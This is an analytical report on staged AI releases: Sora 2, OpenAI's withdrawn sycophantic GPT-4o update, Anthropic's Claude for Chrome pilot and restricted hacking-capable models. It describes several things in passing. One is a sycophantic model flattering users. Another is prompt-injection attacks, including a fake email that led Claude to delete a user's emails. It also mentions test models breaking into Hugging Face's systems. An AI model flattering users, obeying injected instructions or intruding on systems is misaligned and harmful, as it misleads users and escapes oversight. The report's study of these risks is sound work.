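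Altman wrote that OpenAI had discussed the matter at length before launch but could now "do more than just theorize". OpenAI already had practical experience, however. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character* reports that in March 2025, users of GPT-4o's image generator made so many pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli that OpenAI had to add restrictions. The first Sora had also rewritten requests to describe branded objects in general terms and to avoid copying living artists. At the Sora 2 launch, OpenAI blocked music that imitated existing works without waiting for the owners to ask, so it could have been stricter about characters too but chose not to be.

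OpenAI was stricter with software developers. A week after the app launched, *Sora 2 Now Live* (2025), a vendor's notes for its customers, reported that the API rejected copyrighted characters and music, all real people, and any image with a human face.

Living performers had a different problem, because OpenAI's rules already protected them. Sora 2 was supposed to refuse to depict real people without a cameo, but users still generated the voice and face of the actor Bryan Cranston. The invitation phase thus revealed a new problem, a filter that failed in use. Cranston went to the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA. On 20 October OpenAI, Cranston, the union and the main talent agencies issued a joint statement, which Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025) reproduces. OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its safeguards.

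The rule itself was at fault in the case of dead public figures. The system card said that Sora 2 would not make videos of public figures from text and mentioned no exception for the dead, but users could generate videos of Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy, Kurt Cobain and Malcolm X. Videos of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store and making racist remarks spread widely on other social media. Zelda Williams, daughter of the actor Robin Williams, asked people to stop sending her videos of her father.

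King's estate complained, and on 16 October OpenAI blocked videos of him. Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025) reports that OpenAI still saw "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, but accepted that estates should have the final say. In California, heirs control the use of a celebrity's likeness for 70 years after death, so OpenAI had a legal as well as a moral reason to block the videos. But a rule that relies on estates to object protects only people whose heirs notice the videos and know whom to contact.

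Michigan Public also reported that the app had alarmed disinformation researchers. Users could make realistic false footage of real people, such as a video of King fleeing the police, or invent scenes with no famous people in them. None of the October changes specifically addressed invented news footage. OpenAI already blocked some political material, but for the rest it still relied on viewers noticing the watermark.

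These changes suggest that a preview can reveal a problem to everyone and still lead the developer to fix only the parts for which someone can hold it responsible. OpenAI acted within about three weeks on behalf of studios, a well-known actor and the estate of a national hero. All of them had lawyers or a union, and legal rights that OpenAI might have infringed. People misled by a video of a street protest that never happened have no such rights, and so no obvious way to force a change.

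### Did the invitations limit harm?

A waitlist lets the developer choose how many people to admit each week. When users can pass on invitations, they make that choice between them. Suppose OpenAI had started with 1,000 people and every code had brought in someone new. The fifth round of invitations alone would have admitted

1,000 × 4⁵ = 1,024,000 people.

Many codes must have gone unused or to people who would have got in anyway, so actual growth was slower. Each round of invitations is larger than the last only when users bring in more than one newcomer each on average. With four codes per user, that required just over a quarter of the codes to bring in someone new. OpenAI could have slowed the growth by giving each user fewer codes, or one code after a month of good behaviour.

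The app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, even though it required an invitation and was available in only two countries, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI's Sora App Adds Character Cameos and Video Stitching Tools* (2025). Anyone could download the app and wait for a place, so not everyone who downloaded it necessarily had access. The downloads still show that the invitations did not dampen interest, and they may have increased it.

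Invitations may have been something of a safeguard. They limited the number of people making videos while OpenAI fixed its rules, and friends may treat each other better than strangers do, particularly when using each other's faces. But OpenAI's launch posts describe no vetting of invited friends and no penalty for inviting someone who broke the rules.

The larger weakness is that invitations limited who could make videos but not who could see them. One person with access could make a fake video of King, and millions without access could watch it elsewhere. Such videos affected King's daughter whether or not she had an invitation. The number of users matters a good deal for private harms, such as misuse of a friend's cameo, but much less for a public deepfake, where a filter that blocks the video protects people better than a limit on users.

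At the end of October, OpenAI let people in the United States, Canada, Japan and South Korea join without a code "for a limited time", according to MacRumors, and opened the app in Thailand, Taiwan and Vietnam. At about the same time, it added a feature for turning pets and objects into reusable characters. The limited offer looks more like a promotion than a decision to lift a safety restriction, since people who joined during it would stay afterwards. OpenAI never published how many people had access or how often they broke the rules, so outsiders can't tell how much harm the invitations prevented, but they probably did little more than slow growth somewhat.

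### From a near-ban on photographs to attested consent

In July 2025, before Sora 2, OpenAI's general policy already forbade users to edit pictures of real people without those people's explicit consent, according to its *Creating images and videos in line with our policies*. OpenAI built limits into Sora 2 instead of relying on users to follow that rule. It restricted uploads of photorealistic people, barred all video uploads, and made the cameo the only approved way to put a real person in a video. The October feature for pets and objects left these limits in place.

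OpenAI relaxed the rule in *Creating with Sora safely*, dated 23 March 2026. Users could now make videos from photographs of family and friends after attesting that the people pictured had consented. OpenAI applied stricter filters to these videos than to cameos, and stricter ones still if the photograph showed a child or someone who looked young. It also added a watermark whenever a user shared one of these videos.

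Attested consent is a much weaker check than a cameo, which the person shown had to record. OpenAI's Custom Voices also requires the speaker to record a statement of consent. Someone in an uploaded photograph might not have had a Sora account or known that the video existed, and OpenAI described no way for that person to find or delete it. They could report it for abuse only if they came across it. The stricter filters could stop sexual or violent videos of a person who had not agreed to appear, but not ordinary videos of them.

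OpenAI said it was allowing more creative expression "as we continue to strengthen Sora's guardrails". It reported no error rate for the new filters and no results from the pilot that had begun in December 2024 to answer this question. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that downloads of the app had fallen 45% by January. Letting people animate family photographs could have brought users back, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to relax the rule, but no published document shows that it acted for that reason.

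Other parts of the post suggest what OpenAI had learned. In September, OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) had given a light-hearted example of the control people would have over their cameos, which was that they could insist on always wearing a fedora. By March they could also block major changes to their appearance and scenes that embarrassed them. Presumably some users' friends had made videos like that. The watermark rule became less strict, as all videos carried a visible watermark in September but only "many" did by March.

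### Why OpenAI closed Sora

The day after publishing those rules, OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora. Windows Central's *OpenAI shock as firm shuts down popular Sora AI video generation app* remarked that new guidelines did not suggest a product about to end. Sora became unavailable on 26 April 2026, about five weeks after OpenAI published the rules, so the rule on attested consent was not in place long enough to show whether it worked.

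OpenAI attributed the closure to growing demand for computing power. It told Engadget that the Sora team would keep researching world simulation to improve robots (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*). Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that OpenAI was spending $15 million a day on users' videos, which would come to almost $5.5 billion a year, and quotes an executive who called this "completely unsustainable". *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* (Field, 2026) adds that Sora earned too little to justify the computing power it used, and that industry sources thought it had fallen behind rival models.

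These accounts agree with each other and with what Altman wrote in the first days of Sora 2. He said that people were each making many more videos than OpenAI had expected, often for very small audiences, and that the company would "have to somehow make money for video generation". The invitation phase had therefore exposed almost at once the problem that later ended the product. OpenAI had announced that the app would be free, with generous limits, and it kept adding countries.

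AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) noted that deepfakes had alarmed Hollywood and others, but OpenAI did not give safety as a reason for closing the app. According to Field's article, civil society groups complained that people harmed by Sora videos still had no redress. Closing the app stopped new videos but could not remove those that users had copied to other sites.

The closure also ended the most promising settlement of the copyright dispute, Disney's agreement to license more than 200 characters for use in Sora and invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reports that Disney was to receive stock warrants instead of a cash licensing fee. According to Axios, no money had changed hands when the two companies dropped the deal.

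Sora may return for a smaller group of users. In October 2026 OpenAI was negotiating with a new company that makes AI video tools for filmmakers, according to 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. The company's founders include the Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg and Bill Peebles, who used to lead the Sora project. The company would adapt the model and sell it as a professional tool, and OpenAI would receive a stake in the company. They had not settled whether OpenAI would hand over the model's weights, which would mean giving up control over who could use it.

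## Small tests in 2025: a ChatGPT update withdrawn and a browser agent piloted

People who joined Sora knew they were trying something new, but an update to an existing product can reach users without their noticing. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, after testing the new version on a small share of users. It withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people. Four months later Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave 1,000 subscribers an agent that acts in their web browser, and it widened access over the following year. Both companies started with a small group, but only Anthropic had measured the risk that worried it most.

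### The checks before the April update

OpenAI trains its updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to prompts, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

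OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that came next. Offline evaluations, which involve no members of the public, scored the new version on maths, coding, chat and personality. Safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly covered harm a malicious user might cause. Staff who specialise in the model's behaviour also talked to the new version, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check".

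The last check was an A/B test, in which a company gives two versions of a product to separate groups and compares the results. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people preferred, and how much they used ChatGPT. An A/B test counts as a phase, but these users hadn't applied to be testers, and OpenAI didn't ask them what they thought was wrong.

A handful of candidates reached this stage, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The clear winner was a version known internally as HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day.

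None of these checks tested specifically for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people or agree with them too readily. OpenAI's guidelines for its models discouraged it, and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

Some of the expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but they had no measurement to support that impression. OpenAI had to choose between it and the A/B results, and released the update because the trial users liked it. Accounts differ on how specific the testers' warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review.

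### Why the trial favoured the faulty version

The trial measured approval, which flattery increases. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to flattery in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Across the experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would return. They also became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologise.

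Those are close to the quantities OpenAI was tracking, so a more flattering model should do better in such a trial. The effect probably wouldn't be the same size, because the experiments compared endorsement with disapproval, with no neutral condition, and two versions of GPT-4o would have differed much less.

OpenAI had also used thumbs ratings both to train the update and to judge it. If the training taught the model to get more thumbs-ups without being more useful, this would look like an improvement in the trial, because the trial used the same ratings.

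The ratings were probably not the only cause. OpenAI thought that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in open models and found that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, generally added the most. This suggests that dropping the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would not have been enough and that OpenAI needed to measure sycophancy directly, though it doesn't explain why one version of GPT-4o was more sycophantic than the last.

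Averages also hide harm to small groups. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and constant agreement may be dangerous for them. OpenAI hasn't said how many people were in the April trial, but if there were 100,000, only about 70 would have been in this group, too few for any harm to them to noticeably change an average rating.

### Two days at full scale

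OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the model. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

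That is fast, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. This post was the company's first explanation, and VentureBeat (2025) dates it to the night of 29 April. In it, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. The company did not disclose the testers' warning until three days later.

The public was larger than the trial group and also gave more detailed feedback. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down carries very little information, while a posted screenshot can show what is wrong and let others check whether it happens to them. OpenAI could have got this detail from far fewer people by asking trial users for written comments. It could also have held the rollout at a tenth of its users over that first weekend. Some 50 million weekly users could still have complained, and the other 450 million would never have received the faulty version.

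Full-scale use was also much worse at revealing milder sycophancy. The version OpenAI restored dated from late March, and Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. In March, Altman and other executives had already received a series of odd emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. So OpenAI noticed the obvious sycophancy in a weekend, but a milder form stayed in the default model until August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Three of those people died, though the reporters don't attribute the cases to particular versions.

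### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat behavioural faults, such as deception or a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on testers' impressions "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". Under that rule, OpenAI should not have released the April update, although it did not say how strong an impression would have to be or who would judge it. It also planned an occasional "alpha" phase for volunteers who want to give direct feedback, and promised to announce small updates and their known limitations.

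The best sign of a real change came with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. OpenAI reported that the model was less sycophantic, based partly on A/B tests. In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI had run the same kind of test in April, but this time it checked the answers themselves for sycophancy.

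The incentive that favoured HH remains. Some users found GPT-5 cold. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

### Claude for Chrome and the danger it started from

Anthropic's agent is a Chrome extension that lets Claude read pages, click buttons and fill in forms, using accounts the user is already logged into. Anthropic opened it on 26 August 2025 to 1,000 subscribers to its premium Max plan, drawn from a waitlist. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Anthropic asked for people who were comfortable with Claude acting on their behalf and whose computers held nothing safety-critical.

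Anthropic was most worried about prompt injection. An agent receives web pages, emails and its user's instructions all as text, so it can mistake page or email content for instructions. An attacker can hide an instruction in a page, perhaps in white text on a white background, and the agent may carry it out as if the user had asked. In one of Anthropic's tests, an email posing as a message from the security team led Claude to delete the user's emails without checking first.

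Before the pilot opened, Anthropic ran 123 test cases covering 29 kinds of attack. The new safeguards reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 23.6% to 11.2%. They included better standing instructions and a ban on financial, adult and piracy sites, and Anthropic had begun testing classifiers that look for suspicious instructions. It ran the tests in an "autonomous mode" in which Claude does not ask permission for most actions. By default, pilot users had to approve risky steps such as purchases, so an attack would often have had to fool the user too.

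On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, the safeguards reduced the attack success rate from 35.7% to 0%. The 0% is weaker evidence if the set was small, and Anthropic did not give its size. The smallest number of attempts that can produce 35.7% is 14, with 5 successes. In 14 attempts, an attack that works one time in six would have about an 8% chance of failing every time.

Willison called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate", and doubted that releasing such an agent could be a good idea without complete protection. His judgment seems right for unsupervised use, since an attacker can send the same email to thousands of people. But he could make this criticism only because Anthropic had published the number before giving anyone access, whereas nobody outside OpenAI could have made a comparable objection to the April update.

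### Each expansion and its figures

Anthropic said it wanted to get these percentages "much closer to zero" before making the extension more widely available. Three weeks later, it expanded access to ten times as many people.

| Start | Who had access | Attack success rate published with the expansion |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | 11.2% with safeguards |
| 16 September 2025 | 10,000 Max subscribers | None |
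| 29 September 2025 | Everyone left on the Max waitlist | None |
| 24 November 2025 | All Max subscribers | 1.4% to 2.4%, depending on the model |
| 18 December 2025 | All paid plans | None |
| August 2026 | All paid plans, now called generally available | 0% to 0.3%, on a harder test |

The dates up to December come from Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025), which list new features for the September and December expansions but report no safety results. A release to ten thousand people is arguably still a pilot. The November expansion is harder to call one, since anyone who paid for the Max plan could now have the extension. By the usual definition, the extension was then generally available, nine months before Anthropic described it that way.

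Anthropic gave better resistance to prompt injection as the reason for the November phase. It had built an automated attack system that combined known techniques and could make 100 attempts in each simulated setting. Against Claude Opus 4.5, then its newest model, 8.0% of attacks succeeded with no safeguards, 7.6% with the safeguards from the August launch and 1.4% with the new ones.

The launch safeguards had roughly halved the attack success rate in August, but against the November attacker they cut it by only 5% for Opus 4.5, and by no more than about 22% for any of the four models tested. The November safeguards also did worse on a later test. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that when professional red-teamers supplied stronger attacks, Opus 4.5 with the best protection available in November failed 16.7% of the time, compared with 1.4% before. Some of that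 gap may come from other changes, as Anthropic had also replaced the model that graded the results and let Claude reason before acting. The latest rates are 0% for Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 and 0.3% for Fable 5, and Anthropic classed all the successful attacks as low in severity. Still, there is reason to be careful with these figures, because both earlier sets of safeguards looked good until they faced the next test.

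The figures also depend on how many tries the attacker gets. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a separate benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, in which a single strong attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6% and a hundred attempts 63%. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the figures would be

1 − 0.953¹⁰ ≈ 38% and 1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

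The measured rates are lower because some targets resist no matter how often the attacker tries, but repeated attempts clearly raise the chance of success. Anthropic's 1.4% is the share of individual attacks that succeeded, so it doesn't measure how likely a determined attacker is to get through eventually. Newer models also do much better against repeated attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test.

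### How much came from real use

All these percentages come from staged attacks. Anthropic measured the August rates before the pilot had any outside users, the November rates with its own automated attacker, and the 2026 rates with attacks written by professionals. It had justified the pilot by saying that internal testing can't reproduce how people really browse, and it now lists monitoring of real use as one source of the attacks it trains Claude to resist. But it has not published how many injections its users encountered or how many succeeded.

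A pilot of this size probably could not have produced such a rate. Suppose one user in 10,000 ran into a real attack each week. In the three weeks before the first expansion, 1,000 users would have met

1,000 × 3 ÷ 10,000 = 0.3

attacks between them. Most likely there would have been none at all, and a user might not notice a successful one. For a rare harm that someone causes on purpose, staged attacks are the better test. The pilot was better suited to finding out which sites people use and how often they wave through a request for permission, and Anthropic has published no figures on either.

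OpenAI and Anthropic therefore had nearly opposite problems. Flattery was common in ordinary conversations, so OpenAI's trial had all the data it needed, but it measured the wrong thing. Bing Chat's failures in long conversations had been rarer but, like flattery, appeared without an attacker. Anthropic measured the right thing in a laboratory while its pilot ran alongside, and it is unknown how much the pilot contributed.

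Pilot users had also been more cautious than later ones. They approved risky actions themselves, and Anthropic advised them to start with trusted sites. Since August 2026, Claude has approved actions it judges safe unless the user switches this off, and a classifier checks each action first. The pilot blocked financial sites, but Claude can now use them with just the user's permission. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* still says the risk "is not zero" and strongly advises against using the extension to manage money or handle medical information.

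Tests of prompt injection also don't cover every way to attack a browser agent. In July 2026, *Claude’s AI assistant could be manipulated through browser extensions* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that outside researchers had found a weakness in the extension itself and had warned Anthropic about it several times.

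## Models restricted for their hacking ability in 2026: Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it could endanger people other than its users. The model could find security flaws in software, and work out how to attack them, better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave it to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair their code before models with similar abilities spread. In September OpenAI faced a similar decision about GPT-6 Astra, and it planned to give paying customers access within days.

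### Project Glasswing

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use, for example to crash a computer or take control of it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, describes one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let anyone who could connect to a machine running OpenBSD crash it. In FFmpeg, a widely used video program, automated testing tools had run a faulty line of code five million times without detecting the flaw. Mythos Preview found nearly all such flaws without human guidance.

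Attackers and defenders both want a list of the software flaws such a model can find. Anthropic reasoned that defenders who got the list first could fix the flaws before anyone exploited them. Its partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, along with more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that work on open-source security.

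Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview itself generally available. It hoped to release other models of the same class, but said it first needed safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to test the safeguards on a less capable model, but did not say how reliable they had to be.

### More flaws than people could fix

The partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in about a month, according to the 22 May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model's help two versions before.

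Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Mythos Preview estimated that 6,202 of the flaws it found there were high or critical. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of these. About 91% were real, and 62.4% were as severe as the model had estimated. If the checked flaws were typical, the scan had found about

6,202 × 0.624 ≈ 3,870

serious vulnerabilities. That is still a very large number, but more than a third of the model's "serious" findings were either less serious or not real.

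Repairs took much longer. Someone has to reproduce each flaw, check that no fix exists and write a report. The software's maintainers, who are often volunteers, then have to write a patch, and users have to install it. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic expected many more patches soon, because maintainers conventionally get 90 days to fix a flaw before it becomes public.

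Most of those patches did not come within the 90 days. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, counted 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had disclosed by 22 May, 97 of them patched. In September, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, found only 202 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). Even if all 202 were for flaws disclosed by May, maintainers had fixed only about 13% of those flaws. Anthropic's own dashboard listed 421 fixes, which would raise the maximum to 26%. Garrity could not reconcile the two counts.

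Garrity also compared severity ratings for the flaws in the ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. He doubted Anthropic's claim that over 91% of its findings were real, since it had withdrawn more of them (245) than maintainers had fixed. That comparison is a little unfair, because a fix takes longer than a withdrawal, and the withdrawn findings were about 9% of the ledger, roughly the share Anthropic's claim implies. But most of the findings were still waiting for a verdict, so the withdrawn share could grow.

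The head start therefore helped most where a company could repair its own code. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning product that ran on a weaker public model, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, mostly because they did not have to persuade volunteers to make the fixes. For open-source software, the preview produced a long list of known but unrepaired flaws. Maintainers had already patched 18 of the ledger's findings before Anthropic reported them, so other people were evidently finding some of the same flaws, and attackers could find them too.

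### The June expansion

On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company chose organisations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new group included power, water, healthcare and communications providers, and many suppliers whose software other organisations rely on. This rule makes sense when places are scarce, because a small hospital that would not qualify still benefits if its software supplier is included.

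Anthropic expanded access because it thought time was short, whereas developers in earlier rollouts had usually cited improved safeguards. It expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and thought some might release them without protection against misuse. It also wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release.

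The closest rivals needed less time than that. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached a level similar to Mythos in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. By October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting flaws. Most of the open-source repairs had not happened by then.

### Outsiders with access from the first day

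A small group outside the project used Mythos Preview from the day Anthropic announced it. They belonged to a private chat group interested in unreleased models, and they got in partly through the access one member had as a contractor's employee. Bloomberg reported this on 21 April, two weeks after the announcement, when the group could still use the model. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating "a report" of unauthorised access through a supplier, which suggests that it had not noticed the intrusion itself. The Next Web adds that Anthropic had no evidence of access beyond the supplier's systems.

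The group used the model to build simple websites, not for cyberattacks, according to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did*. This may be why nobody noticed, since a classifier designed to detect attacks wouldn't normally flag a website. To catch the group, Anthropic would have had to check who was using the model as well as what they asked for.

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, who thought that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access and that a leak "was bound to happen". Lindner also concluded that China must already have got in, but the only evidence he offered was how easily the chat group had done it. Security depends on the number of people and accounts with access, which can be large even when the list has only 50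 organisations.

In June Anthropic required its new partners to meet security requirements before they got access. Those requirements would not have kept this group out, because the contractor worked for Anthropic, not a partner. Anthropic could still revoke the outsiders' access, which Stability AI could not do after the Stable Diffusion leak.

### Publicity, large firms and public agencies

Altman called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". Announcing that a product is too dangerous to sell does attract attention, and people had made the same complaint about GPT-2, but this time there was independent evidence of the model's ability. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it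 averaged 22 steps. The result shows a real advance over earlier models, but it doesn't show that Mythos Preview could break into a well-run company, because the test network was weakly defended and nobody was watching for intruders.

About a week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI also released a model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, only to selected users. Business Today (2026) reported that by the end of April OpenAI was planning to offer GPT-5.5-Cyber through "trusted access". OpenAI's decision on Astra later that year suggests that it took the danger seriously, although it might have been copying a successful piece of marketing.

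Another complaint was that Glasswing favoured large companies. Lindner expected smaller ones to struggle to keep up with AI-assisted attacks. Anthropic answered that its partners' software reaches billions of people, so repairing it protects many who never use the model. The company also gave qualifying customers the tools its partners had used, to run with public models.

That addresses the concern about safety better than the concern about competition. Mythos Preview helped one partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, but banks outside the project had no access to that help. Anthropic acknowledged in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. About 200 organisations had access at the time.

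In April the National Security Agency, which gathers foreign intelligence, was already using Mythos Preview, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American infrastructure, was not. It is unclear who was responsible for this uneven access. Tech Brew, citing Axios, reported that the White House was working on making a version available to more agencies. Anthropic said that it had been discussing the model with US officials and was ready to help federal, state and local government. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* that by late June the government had tested Mythos on classified systems and found vulnerabilities. That seems to support the critics' point, since public bodies had as much to repair as the companies did.

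### From a temporary preview to permanent tiers

Later in June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public under a new name, Claude Fable 5, and gave vetted partners Claude Mythos 5. A US export-control order soon interrupted access to both, but the split between public and partner models remained after access resumed.

| 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations |
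| 2 June | Mythos Preview | About 150 more |
| June | Fable 5 | The public, with safeguards |
| June | Mythos 5 | A small group of vetted partners |
| October | Mythos 5.1 and others | Security teams approved for one of three tiers |
| November | Fable 5.2 | The public, with safeguards |
| November | Mythos 5.2 | Vetted security teams and life scientists |

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards that block or limit its answers in risky areas such as hacking and biology, while Mythos is for people whose work Anthropic has checked. Anthropic chose its partners under Glasswing, but security professionals can now apply to its Cyber Verification Program, which absorbed the Glasswing members into its "Specialized Access" tier in October. Biologists can apply to a similar programme. Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data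 for 30 days by default to look for misuse.

The restricted model has also become an ordinary product in some ways. Mythos Preview was to cost $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) after the free credits, while Mythos 5.2 starts at $8.

This arrangement gives Fable's users most of what the model can do without waiting for Anthropic to decide what to do about hacking. In earlier rollouts, restrictions also blocked harmless uses. For example, only testers could use GPT-4's image input while OpenAI withheld it. On one test of scientific work, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, so the safeguards made little difference to researchers there. Anthropic's comparison doesn't include Fable's scores on the hacking tests, so it doesn't show how much the safeguards block.

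It also reports that Opus 5.5, another model that Anthropic sells with safeguards, scored 67.6% on one of the hacking tests with those safeguards switched off, while Mythos 5.1, available only to vetted users, scored 61.7%. By this measure, ordinary Opus 5.5 customers were using a model at least as capable of hacking as the restricted one. A jailbreak that works on Opus or Fable could therefore undo much of what the vetting achieves.

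It's also hard to judge whether the safeguards were ready in June. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had Mythos-class models in February and waited until June for stronger cyber safeguards. Amodei thought Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk" of its lead by waiting. But Anthropic still said on 2 June that such safeguards did not exist, and it released Fable 5 less than a month later. The safeguards may have been close to finished. If Anthropic had published a target in April, outsiders could have checked whether it met the target or lowered it.

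### The November pause

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of its most advanced new models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. He wrote that these were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause had delayed some launches. Amodei also argued that developers needed to slow down, but that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable.

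Press coverage confused this with a separate decision. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the company was delaying a model's public release by six weeks. But *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from the essay that applies the six weeks to pretraining, the first and longest stage of building the next model. The pause on releases depends on a condition and has no set end date.

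Anthropic had a commercial reason to release the models, so the pause is some evidence that it takes the condition seriously. But only Anthropic can judge when it has met the condition, just as only OpenAI could judge when GPT-4o's voice met its "safety and reliability bar". Anthropic hasn't published the standard its classifiers failed to meet, or by how much they missed it. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had held one frontier model back from full use by its own staff while it strengthened monitoring. That adds a phase before outside testing, which makes sense if a model might do damage without being asked to.

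### GPT-6 Astra: days instead of months

OpenAI had that danger in mind when it prepared GPT-6 Astra. During the summer, models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI learned of it only a week later. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, to isolate its test environments and monitor them more closely.

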